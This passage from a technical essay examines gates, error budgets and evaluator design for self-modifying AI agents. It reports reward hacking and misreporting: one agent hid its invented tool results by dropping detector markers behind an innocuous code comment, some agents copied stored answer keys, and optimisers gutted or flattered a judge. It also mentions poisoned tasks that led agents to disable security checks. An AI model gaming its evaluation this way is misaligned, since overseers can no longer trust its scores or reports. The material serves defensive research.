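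The gate compares totals, so a candidate can still pass if it fails a case that the current version handles, as long as it fixes another that the current version fails. In a hospital, the new failure might be a duplicated drug order and the fixed case a wrongly formatted date. The benchmark would not show the difference in harm because it scores whether the agent followed procedure, not what happens to patients.

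### How many cases the test needs

Many individual outcomes can change while the average score barely moves. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, tested three accepted changes to an airline-service agent on 50 tasks each. Twenty outcomes went from pass to fail and eighteen from fail to pass. When they compared the unchanged agent with itself, about 8% of the outcomes differed. With that much noise, a gate with a limit of 0.5% and no fresh baseline would usually reject an unchanged agent.

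Noise can also make a useless change look good. If a gate tests a change that has no effect on two cases, and each case has a 10% chance of improving by luck and a 10% chance of getting worse, a formula in *ScienceClaw* (2026) gives the change a 17% chance of passing when any net gain is enough. If both cases must improve, the chance falls to 1%. *SAGE* applies the same reasoning in its statistical test. Five wins and three losses is a net gain of two cases, but if wins and losses were equally likely, a change would win at least five of eight cases 36% of the time. The chance of winning all eight would be 1 in 256.

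Such a test limits the risk for only one candidate at a time. If a loop tries twenty useless candidates, and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers single comparisons and that the loop reuses the same validation cases. A lender can reduce the problem by setting aside *held-out cases* that neither the proposer nor the gate ever uses, and testing the accepted version on them before release. The held-out cases remain useful only if nobody revises the candidate after seeing the result.

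A count of zero regressions also means little without the number of cases tested. According to Wang and Qi, showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is at most 5% takes about 59 separate cases without an error, because 0.95 multiplied by itself 59 times is just under 0.05. They applied this to errors by the program or model that scores the agent, but the same arithmetic applies to regressions. Showing at the same confidence that a change breaks at most 0.5% of cases takes about 600 protected cases with no failures. With no failures, the lender's 400 cases can show only that a change breaks at most about 0.75% of applications similar to the stored ones. Running one case four times does not count as four cases, because the runs tend to fail together.

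Random sampling is a poor way to find rare, severe harm, so some of the test cases should be designed to make the change fail. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a gate that uses such cases. One candidate rule made an agent edit a calendar event instead of creating a new one. The rule fixed the original problem, but it also took effect when the user had asked for a second event or wanted only to change a reminder. The gate had the rule narrowed to the situations it was meant for, which removed the failures and kept 73.1% of the gain. Another rule required an agent to follow a tool's suggestion without checking the user's instructions again. It failed 5 of 16 tests designed to make it fail, and no simple narrowing separated the good cases from the bad, so the gate rejected it. For the lender's candidate B, such a test might be an applicant with two good tax returns from a business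 that closed last month.

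## How individually acceptable changes add up to a failure

A gate that checks one change at a time compares each version only with the one before it. It may show that version 16 can still do almost everything version 15 could, and that version 17 can still do almost everything version 16 could, but it never compares version 115 with version 15.

Akhtyamov's credit simulation let each change break up to 0.5% of the cases that the current version handled correctly. If the lender accepted a hundred changes under that rule, each change used its full allowance, and no broken case recovered, only about 61% of the applications that the first version got right would still come out right (0.995^100). The average score could still rise, because every change also has to repair something. The gate cannot detect the cumulative loss because it stops protecting a case once a change breaks it.

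Accepted rules can also conflict. A loop that tests thousands of candidates on the same cases will accept some that pass only by chance.

### Small losses within the tolerance

Medical statisticians use the term *bio-creep* for the gradual decline in effectiveness that happens when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the last approved one. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated bio-creep for diagnostic software whose maker keeps proposing updates. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than five percentage points, and at least one of them rose.

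In one simulation, each proposal lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Any single proposal was acceptable, but every two together lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen steps and then alternately declined and improved. The final sensitivity depended on which earlier version an update had to match:

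| Comparison | Slowly worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates at all | 78.8% | 69.7% |

When each proposed change was compared with the latest version, the software's performance fell by seven points. Comparison with the first version nearly stopped the decline, but it worked poorly when the first version was weak, because the software could lose most of its gains and still beat that version. Comparison with every approved version worked in both cases and capped the expected number of bad approvals, but the software benefited less from good proposals. When each proposal improved both measures by four points, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under this stricter policy, against 77.1% for comparison with the latest version.

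The lender could get much of this protection by keeping a fixed list of every stored case that any released version has handled correctly, and limiting how many of those cases the current version may get wrong in total. Errors from successive changes would then count toward one limit, instead of each change getting a new allowance. Someone would have to relabel the cases whenever lending policy changes, and running them would make every test longer.

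### Six reminders

*HarnessX*, published in June 2026, used a gate that rejected any edit that made the system fail a task it had previously solved. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled telecom customers' requests while a second model edited the harness. The requests came from τ³-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether an agent follows a company's rules in conversation.

In rounds 2 to 6, the system accepted five edits that each added a reminder. The share of tasks that complied with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100% by round 4, then fell to 94.7% by round 6 as later reminders began to conflict with earlier ones. In round 7, the system accepted a sixth reminder, and compliance fell another 14.0 percentage points to 80.7%.

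The gate allowed two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. A task that the agent gets right with probability p therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 99.8% at p = 0.95 and still 91% at p = 0.7. A customer gets only one attempt, so an edit can raise the failure rate on a customer's request from 5% to 30%, and the gate will usually record no change.

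According to *HarnessX*, no individual edit violated the rule because the reminders slightly lowered performance on many tasks, and none of the losses was large enough to flip a result. That explains the slow decline better than the final drop. The published percentages fit a set of 114 tasks, which would mean 108 were solved before the sixth reminder and 92 after it. If the gate had rerun all 108 with the sixth reminder in place, the chance of every one passing would have been practically zero, so the gate probably tested the edit on less than the full set.

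The total had already fallen by about six tasks since round 4, a warning that required no special calculation. The model that reviewed the edits also flagged that all five earlier ones were of the same type, but it approved the sixth because most of its predictions had come true and the log listed no regressions. The system had recovered by round 9, after an edit that replaced the accumulated reminders with a structural change.

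The same gate did worse on GAIA, a set of multi-step research questions. With GPT-5.4, the success rate peaked at 73.8% in round 4 and ended at 49.5%. *HarnessX* then tried keeping several versions of the harness, each for its own group of tasks, and starting a new version whenever an edit helped some tasks and hurt others. This run ended at 87.4%, though this was measured on the same tasks that had guided the edits. For a lender, separate versions would mean that two applicants face different rules and that each version has fewer stored cases for testing.

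### Rules that fail only together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for changes that are safe alone but unsafe in combination. In its example, one change adds Bob to the group of people who may use the firm's bank accounts, and another adds an account to the agent's memory. Bob can reach the money only after both changes, because he needs both permission and an account to use.

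The experiment tested combinations of changes that no attacker had written. For each pair, it ran an agent with neither change, with each one alone, and with both. In 1,411 pairs, the agent was safe and still did its job in the first three configurations. With both changes active, 43 of these pairs produced a safety violation. The rate was 14% on one benchmark (22 of 157 pairs) and 1.5% on another (19 of 1,243). Another 18 failures occurred only when three changes were active together, although every pair among the three was safe.

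This experiment tested each change alone, on the original harness. The lender's gate tests each new candidate together with the rules already in force, but it detects the problem only if a stored case uses both rules. For example, a later rule might let the agent skip the tax-office check when a registered accountant uploads the tax return. That would have been a small risk when tax returns only supported payslips. But candidate B lets a return be an applicant's only evidence of income, and the four hundred old applications may not include one with a forged return from an accountant.

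Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If memory, instructions and tools each hold n entries, there are 3n² + n³ combinations of two or three entries from different components. That is 1,300 combinations with ten entries in each component and 132,500 with fifty, at which point one more entry adds 2,600. Zhang and colleagues instead use a language model to predict which entries might interact, and they check a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. Interactions the model fails to predict go unchecked. This method lowered the failure rate to at most 1.27% and required checks on 20% to 34% of actions.

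A less demanding remedy is to retest all active rules periodically. The Self-Healing Harness does this by replaying all captured failures under the current rules and raising an alarm if any score on any of them drops by 0.05. The retest missed the one decline that mattered, which occurred with GPT-5.6 Luna on a benchmark of office tasks. The agent's advantage over an agent without the harness fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the run to −0.016 in the last, while the active rules grew from 13 to 70. Tayebati and colleagues give three possible reasons: the captured failures were a narrow sample of the work, the loss was small on each of many tasks, and a replay may not reproduce how the agent searches through seventy rules during live work.

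The results do not show whether the decline came from rules contradicting each other or merely crowding the context. The decline may also have been mostly chance. It had a p-value of 0.022, but it occurred in one of five configurations, three of which trended upwards. If the rules had no effect over time, the chance of at least one p-value that low among five independent tests would be about 10%.

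### Passing by luck

The gain clause in Akhtyamov's gate required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to be above zero. A candidate that reshuffles errors without reducing them on average passes this clause about 2.5% of the time. If all 7,449 candidates in the simulation had been useless in this way, about 186 would have looked like improvements (7,449 × 0.025).

This illustrates scale and is not an estimate of what happened. In the simulation, 1,809 candidates cleared the clause, nearly ten times as many as chance alone would produce. Most of these presumably did reduce false alarms, often by flagging too few people. Candidates that made false alarms more common had less than a 2.5% probability of clearing the clause, and those that changed no decision could not clear it because their gain was exactly zero. The regression test then removed most of the candidates that had cleared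 the clause.

A useless change is less dangerous than a harmful one, but it still adds a rule that can interact with others. Reusing the same test cases makes the problem worse, because part of each accepted version's score comes from fitting those particular cases. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore requires new reference data after every accepted change.

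*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with image classifiers in which a second round of training seemed to improve accuracy by 0.43 percentage points on the images used to choose the candidate. On 25,000 fresh draws from a separate pool, the gain was −0.016 points, and the gate kept the old model. The experiment could draw on fifty thousand images that were already labelled, but the lender would have to wait for new loans to run their course before it had fresh cases.

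### A total budget for mistakes

Wu and colleagues named their method after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which had to prove that a rewrite was useful. A *statistical Gödel machine* accepts statistical evidence instead, and it limits the chance of error over the whole sequence of changes. The builders set a total error budget δ, say 5%. The procedure for each candidate is then as follows:

1. The system picks a candidate, using any data it likes, and freezes it.
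2. It reserves a slice of the budget for this attempt, before it sees any test results.
3. It runs the candidate and the current version on the same fresh cases.
4. It installs the candidate only if the chance of such a good result from a useless candidate is no larger than the slice.
5. It records the slice as spent, even if the candidate failed or the test broke off.

One valid choice for the k-th slice is δ / [k(k + 1)]. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when the slices are added, and the total never exceeds δ however long the system runs. The probability of accepting at least one bad change is at most the sum of the probabilities for each attempt, so it is also at most δ, even if the changes are not independent.

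The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change improves the expected score. It holds only if the score and the population of cases stay the same, the installed version is exactly the one tested, and the agent cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. The test must also be valid for a candidate chosen using all earlier results, which is why the cases must be fresh. The guarantee covers only the average score, so it does not rule out a rare fatal error.

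The main drawback is the amount of evidence required. Wu and colleagues give a formula for how many paired cases are enough for a simple version of the test. For an 80% chance of accepting a true gain of five percentage points, the formula gives about 8,100 cases at the first attempt, 13,100 at the tenth and 18,200 at the hundredth. More efficient tests need fewer cases, but the lender has only 431.

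It is unclear whether the budget's benefits outweigh this drawback. In one simulation of 2,000 runs, a loop that relied on a quick screen of eight cases accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The statistical Gödel machine accepted no such changes and reached a better final score, but it needed about nine times as many evaluations. A loop that tested every candidate at a flat 5% level, with no shared budget, also accepted no such changes and needed fewer evaluations than the Gödel machine. In a second set of simulations, the budget reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect. It also blocked some real improvements, and the final scores were lower.

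Cai and colleagues use a similar budget to add up gains. If the error probabilities of all steps sum to at most β, then with probability at least 1 − β the total improvement is no smaller than the sum of the minimum gains certified at each step. Their rule also has a ceiling, because it counts the full change allowed on tasks the agent already handles as a possible loss, and a very good agent has too little left to gain to offset that loss. With a failure rate of 5%, an allowed average change of 2% and a combined measurement error of 2%, the rule cannot certify any improvement once the agent scores 96.1% (1 − 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.02).

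### Judging a new policy from old decisions

High-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, is an earlier method with the same type of guarantee. It tests a new decision policy before deployment, using records of what an old policy did. The user sets a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error. The method uses one part of the records to choose a candidate policy and the other part to compute a lower confidence bound on that policy's performance. If the bound is below the minimum, the method returns no new policy.

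The method reweights the records because they reflect the old policy's choices. If the old policy sent a certain kind of application to a human reviewer 10% of the time and the new one would do so 30% of the time, each such record counts three times. The probability that the method returns a policy that performs below the minimum is then no higher than the level the user chose. This guarantee requires known probabilities for the old policy's choices, outcomes within known limits and an environment that stays the same. Some versions of the bound are only approximate for small samples.

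The records also have to include the choices the new policy would make. A lender that has always refused applicants without payslips has no repayment records for them, and reweighting can't supply any. The chosen error level covers a single use of the method, so a lender that repeats it every month needs to divide a total error budget among the months here too.

### When the cases change or the budget runs out

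A self-modifying system can violate the assumption of a constant population through its own edits. Once the lender accepts tax returns, more self-employed people will apply, and the old test cases will represent the new applicants less well. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a sequence of tests fail when the data shift in this way. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, combines a shrinking error budget with a correction for the shift that an edit causes, but does not prove that the combination is safe.

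Even in a constant population, a lifetime error budget leaves less and less for each new test, until only very large improvements can pass. Feng and colleagues avoid this by limiting errors within a moving window of recent decisions, so old tests stop counting against the budget. The lender could then keep improving its agent, but it would have no guarantee covering the agent's whole lifetime. Feng and colleagues suggest approving routine updates automatically and having human experts conduct a comprehensive review every couple of years. Wu and colleagues note that restarting the budget without a separate justification gives up the original guarantee, so the review would have to provide that justification.

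## Why the system must not control its own evaluation

Gates and error budgets are of little use if the agent can influence the evaluator they rely on. An *evaluator* is whatever scores the system's behaviour, such as a rule, a test suite, a person or another model. A loop that keeps high-scoring changes favours whatever raises the score, and because every score has errors, this includes some bad changes. A system that can reach or influence its evaluator will therefore tend to exploit those errors.

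An agent can corrupt its own evaluation without intending to. If the lender's agent edited its code at random and one edit happened to drop failed cases from the log that the gate reads, the gate would record an improvement and keep the edit.

The claim about selection is true almost by definition, but a loop can select only from what the agent proposes. An exploit also competes with real improvements, so the loop is most likely to select it when it is easier to find than they are. The claim about errors needs more defence.

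### Does every score have errors?

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that if agents can run arbitrary programs, no automatic gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, someone can write a candidate that contains a copy of the gate and runs it on the candidate's own code. The candidate then fails at its task if the copy approves and succeeds if the copy rejects, so the gate's decision is wrong either way.

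The theorem does not establish that every gate approves bad changes. A gate that rejects every change approves no bad ones, though it also blocks all progress. The proof also requires a candidate to have enough time to run the whole gate. If the gate tests a fixed number of candidates and stops each one after a fixed time, the proof does not apply, because running the gate takes longer than each candidate is allowed. Such a gate can be exactly right about the score it measures.

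An agent's test score can diverge from the goal even without an adversary. Moser and colleagues construct an example that works for any even number of tasks, say ten. At the start, the agent solves all ten, but too slowly for the test's time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. Periodically retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

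A score can be free of errors when a program can compute the right answer, as in Akhtyamov's simulation. The lender has no such program, and neither does anyone who uses a language model to grade free text.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a machine that may rewrite even its own utility function, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to the current function. The machine therefore cannot simply change the function to give itself a higher score. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test results instead of a proof, so it lacks this protection.

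*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with one simple coding agent, which runs on a frozen language model and has a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive, as its successors, the hyperagents, also do. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then attempts a small set of coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive only if it can still edit code. The best agent's lineage includes two drops in score.

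The success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a set of real software faults and from 14.2% to 30.7% on programming exercises in several languages. These 2025 results used models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are no guide to what agents can do now. The exercise scores illustrate the effect of selection. The best agent scored 38.0% on the small sample of exercises that guided the search, about seven points higher than on the full set, although the starting agent had done equally well on both.

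In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without calling the tool. One log lists six tests as passed, though none of them ran. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which co-developed the system, the agent later read such a log and concluded that its changes had passed. Sakana AI lists this as hacking, but Zhang and colleagues treat it as hallucination. Hallucination seems the more accurate term, since there is no sign that selection had favoured the behaviour.

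The researchers then asked the system to stop inventing tool results, and this time it did exploit the score. The agent's code wrote special markers into the log at each real tool call. A hidden function searched the model's own text for these markers, which could appear there only if the model was imitating a tool. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 points out of 2 with real countermeasures, such as deleting invented tool results. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits. It had stopped writing the markers despite an explicit instruction, so the function found nothing even though the problem remained. A comment in the edited code describes the change as a switch from text markers to a structured format, which a reviewer could easily mistake for routine cleanup.

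The agent could not see or edit the scoring function, but the function read a log that the agent's code produced, so the agent still controlled part of its own evaluation. For the same reason, the lender would have to record its agent's decisions with a program that the agent cannot edit.

Zhang and colleagues found that such exploits occurred more often when the agent could see the scoring function, though they give no numbers. Hiding an evaluator has limits because, as Moser and colleagues point out, an agent that learns which proposals passed can gradually work out what the evaluator rewards.

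It is hard to establish how often self-improving systems interfere with their evaluation. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) used a language model to search published runs for edits that compromise how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions. The model flagged at least one edit in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 73.6% of the hyperagents'. Some flagged edits from the first ten rounds were still present in the final best agents.

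These rates probably greatly overstate how common deliberate-looking exploits are. On edits with known labels, the searching model found 74.9% of the bad ones but also flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a round with ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. The definition also includes edits whether or not they raised the score, so it covers careless record-keeping as well as faked results.

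### A catalogue of failures from document review

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running loops in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise its score. The tests came in ten suites, nine for legal and commercial documents and one for code quality. Wahi counts eleven types of failure in four classes, although the catalogue has twelve entries:

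| Where the evaluation failed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The judging model | It praised tidy code with serious defects, ranked trivial faults above grave ones, rejected correct reasons in unfamiliar words, and justified scores it had already given |
| The scoring program | It hid unreadable answers behind a default score, crashed on correct answers in a new format, and failed correct quotations that left out standard text |
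| The reference answers | An import error reversed some labels, and one case demanded an absurd answer |
| The response to the score | Agents read stored answers, the optimiser copied the judge's favourite phrases, and the judge's own tuning fitted a small sample |

In an early prototype, the model being improved was itself a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge wrote prose in which the scoring program could find no ratings, so the program silently recorded a 3 for everything. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop therefore promoted the placeholder.

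Giving every program a 3 can produce a low average error because 3 is near the middle of the scale. If the reference scores for three programs are 2, 3 and 4, the average error is 0.67. A judge that reads the code and gives 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33, even though it never ranks a worse program above a better one.

In the most literal exploit, which did not require a loop, agents used their file tools to copy the expected answers to a suite of 47 contract cases from earlier test results left in their workspace. They scored 100%. After Wahi deleted the files and removed the agents' file tools, the score was 68.1%. Scores on five other suites also fell from 100%, to between 35.3% and 88.9%. The clean scores may be slightly too low because four cases in one set of tool-free runs timed out while the agent kept trying to open a reference file, but this effect is too small to explain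 the whole difference.

An optimiser without access to files can still learn what a judge rewards. One judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain standard terms, and the optimiser told the agent to begin every explanation with a paragraph full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faulty clauses. Outsiders can also influence a loop. Shah and Kathrotia cite work in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write itself permanent rules that switch off security checks.

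Even an honest optimiser with no access to the evaluator will follow the evaluator's errors. The import error had labelled a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as a mistake, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. Making the evaluator independent of the agent would not have prevented this, because the labels were wrong.

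Wahi also rewrote the code judge's rubric over four rounds, with no lasting gain. Exact agreement with the reference scores then rose from 42.6% to 51.9% when the judge had to write its reasons before its score. Wahi concludes that restricting what a model can do works better than telling it what to value, but the evidence is thin. On 54 code directories, the increase is from 23 matches to 28, and the original rubric had already reached 25. Only 15 of the reference scores came directly from engineers, while the other 39 came from a model tuned to agree with the engineers.

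Wahi is the study's only author, and the systems run on internal infrastructure that nobody else can inspect. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, every model belongs to one family, and each pass rate comes from a single run. The catalogue is good evidence that these failures happen in working systems, but it doesn't estimate how often they happen.

### Separating proposal, judgement and application

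Wahi's response is PROCTOR, a design in which no component both proposes a change and applies it. Three language models can only read and write text, and a fourth component, the orchestrator, holds all the tools. A round proceeds as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs the tests and passes the failed training cases to the critic.
2. The critic diagnoses the failures but may not suggest new wording.
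3. The optimiser drafts a small patch to the agent's instructions. It cannot run tests or apply the patch.
4. The orchestrator puts the patch through four mechanical checks.
5. The auditor, which Wahi calls the Teacher, grades the text of the patch, for example on whether a new rule would hold for unfamiliar cases.
6. The orchestrator applies the patch, repeats the training cases and restores the old instructions if the pass rate has fallen.

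The mechanical checks reject a patch that adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions (five if the critic has called for restructuring). They also reject any text that tells the agent to read files, browse or run commands. The patched instructions must still parse and keep the same output format. The auditor cannot overrule a rejection. Each kind of rejection allows up to three revision attempts, after which the round ends.

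Separating the critic, optimiser and auditor takes little computation. In a round on the largest suite, they processed about 15,000 tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), while running the tests took about 45 million.

Other designs put the boundary in much the same place. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) puts all safeguards, including a check that accepts only edits to the harness, in parts that the agent cannot modify. Shah and Kathrotia add that an edited harness should never have wider access to files or the network than its parent.

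PROCTOR also holds out some cases at the start. The language models never see them, and after each round the orchestrator reads only the overall pass rate. On a suite of 100 cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. Wahi takes this as evidence that the improvement was general, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is two more passes. Seven of the ten suites were too small to have any held-out cases.

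The last safeguard is a planted case that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a mistake in a contract case, where the stored answer called a full stop in a standard preamble a fatal violation. Agents that copied stored answers passed the case, which exposed the copying. A perfect score now triggers an investigation. The lender could plant a sound application with the stored answer "refuse, reason 77", where no reason 77 exists. It would have to keep this case away from the critic, or the optimiser might write a rule that produces the planted answer. Even then, a planted case fails to catch an agent that copies only some of the answers.

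Wahi counts each of the 13 rejections or reversions logged over about fifty rounds as a bad promotion prevented, but the details support a smaller number. Two were patches rejected for having more than one example, although the optimiser's instructions allowed three. Another is the deleted rubric, which Wahi says only a human audit caught. The single alarm from a planted case appears to be the discovery of the copied answers, which happened in early runs without a sandbox. That leaves three patches that told the agent to read files or run commands, and six that the orchestrator reversed because the pass rate had dropped.

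The auditor had approved all six patches that were later reversed, including one that cut a test suite's pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Most of the protection came from retesting, which any careful loop would include. The auditor never saw the patches that the mechanical checks stopped, so the figures don't show whether it would have caught them.

### When the auditor is also a language model

Wahi defends using one unreliable language model to contain others on the grounds that the auditor can only veto. A patch needs both to pass the mechanical checks and to get the auditor's approval, so the auditor cannot let through a patch that fails the checks. If the auditor approved everything, the loop would be as safe as it would be without an auditor.

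This is a good reason to add an auditor, but a weak reason to rely on one. After a rejection, the optimiser revises the patch with the auditor's objections still in its context. If an auditor wrongly approved a bad patch 20% of the time, and its verdicts were independent, the patch would be approved within three attempts 49% of the time. Wahi concedes that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only suit the auditor better.

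The retest has a similar weakness. In the two contract suites, a language model judges whether the agent's free text meets a written requirement, and in the seven compliance suites, a language model compares the agent's reasons with a reviewer's. The patch that copied the judge's phrases would have passed this retest easily. PROCTOR has limited the judge's power on those suites, but a model's output still helps determine which changes are kept.

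Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If a judge and an auditor each miss 20% of bad patches independently, 4% get past both, but if they miss the same patches, 20% get past both. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that models with shared training data may have correlated biases, so a second prompt or a second judge does not guarantee independence. All of PROCTOR's models come from one family. Tests that the agent writes for itself have the same problem because they can contain the misunderstanding that produced the change.

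A better arrangement uses one evaluator to guide the changes and a different kind to report the results. Tayebati and colleagues used a scoring service to guide the agent's new rules and the benchmarks' own graders to determine the published success rates. The lender could use a model to compare candidate versions every night and have loan officers grade a sample of decisions without knowing which version made them.

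### What fixed checks cannot read

Fixed checks cannot assess what an instruction means. PROCTOR's scan for forbidden instructions matches known phrases, so an optimiser can get past it by rewording the instruction. No scan can determine whether a rule such as "flag terms longer than 24 months" comes from a professional standard or from three failed test cases that happened to exceed 24 months. The text is the same in both cases, but only the rule from the standard is likely to hold for new contracts.

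The checks are still worth having because they limit what a patch can do even when nobody has understood it correctly. An agent without file tools cannot open the answer key, however the optimiser words its instructions, so removing the tools is better than scanning for sentences that mention them.

Even a check as strict as a mathematical proof depends on who writes the claim to be proved. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness with machine-checked proofs of its guarantees. An agent that could edit the theorem might weaken it or add a convenient assumption, and the proof would still pass. The design therefore gives control of the specification to someone other than the optimiser.

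Questions of meaning then go to the auditor, the retest and, where the stakes are high, a person. Moser and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply to a gate that consults a person, but this does not show that people judge such changes well. The lender can make judging them easier by requiring every new rule to cite a paragraph of its lending policy. A program can check that the paragraph exists, and a credit officer can check that it supports the rule.

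### Changing the evaluator

The evaluator will eventually have to change, because lending policy changes, people find errors in the reference answers, and a provider may withdraw the model that does the judging. If the evaluator and the agent change at the same time, nobody can tell which change affected the score.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends scoring the same frozen versions of the system with both the old and the new evaluator. Suppose the lender's version 15 scores 90% with the old evaluator and 95% with the new one, while version 16 scores 93% with the new one. Version 16 is worse than version 15 by the new evaluator's standard, and its apparent gain over the original 90% comes from more lenient scoring.

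This comparison distinguishes a change in the agent from a change in the judge, but it cannot show which judge is right. To find out, the lender needs some decisions that people have graded without using either judge. It should also release the new judge separately from any change to the agent, with approval from someone who isn't responsible for the agent's score.

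## Fixed pipelines and autonomous agents on the control path

A *control path* is the series of steps that determines whether something with lasting effects goes ahead. A self-modifying system has two. In the lender's system, the action path determines whether a refusal letter or a payment goes out, and the change path determines whether a new version of the agent's instructions takes effect. The gate, evaluator and approver are on the change path, so they control which changes reach the agent but not what it does with the next application.

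Either path can be a *deterministic pipeline*, in which code fixes the order of the steps and the rules for branching. A pipeline may still call a language model for a single step, such as reading a tax return. The alternative is to let an *autonomous agent* choose the steps. For the lender, this gives four combinations:

| | Fixed procedure decides on changes | Agent decides on changes |
|---|---|---|
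| **Fixed steps for each application** | Code runs the screening, and a gate tests each new version | Code runs the screening, and an agent rewrites and releases that code |
| **Agent chooses the steps** | An agent screens applicants, and a gate tests edits to its instructions | An agent screens applicants and keeps whichever of its own edits it prefers |

The lender in the running example is at the bottom left. The top-right combination is easy to misjudge because an auditor can read the rules applied to every application tonight, but an agent may have replaced them by tomorrow night. A bank asking whether a supplier's system is deterministic should ask about both paths.

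Mechanical checks on prompt edits are already a good reason to use fixed code on the change path. It is harder to decide whether to use it on the action path, because fixed code removes some of what makes an agent useful.

### Same steps, same output, right answer

"Deterministic" can mean that a process runs the same steps in the same order every time, or that it returns identical output for identical input. These properties do not always go together, and neither makes the output correct. If the lender's code compares monthly income with a threshold meant for annual income, it follows the same steps for every applicant and gives each the same answer on every run, but wrongly refuses nearly all of them.

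A process can also vary its steps and still get the right result. In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), an agent repeatedly built a workflow that finds genetic variants in DNA samples. The workflows differed from run to run, but the result matched the reference exactly in 95% of the runs that could be evaluated. One run added a quality filter that the reference did not have, and two produced no usable result.

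*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) separates three things a user might want: byte-identical text, stable results on each task, and stable averages over many tasks. The lender needs stable results for each applicant. It can tolerate two wordings of the same refusal letter, but not a refusal on Monday and an approval on Tuesday for the same file.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

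A language model computes a score for every possible next token, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which a large Qwen model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

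The cause is a combination of rounding and shared servers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding has discarded the 0.1. If it subtracts first, it gets 0.1. A server handles several users' requests together in a *batch*, and the arithmetic routines split their sums differently for different batch sizes. The number of other requests on the server can therefore change the last digits of a score. This usually makes no difference, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may differ.

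Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in a model's output to changes in the batch. The same batch gives the same result every time, so the lab argues that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, plays no part in normal text generation. Fixing the random seed does not remove the variation because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the sampling.

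Arithmetic routines that add in the same order at every batch size solve the problem. With them, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, they increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) calls the method a poor fit for live services and reports that deterministic inference is used mostly for debugging and verification. A lender that rents its model can use these routines only if the provider offers them.

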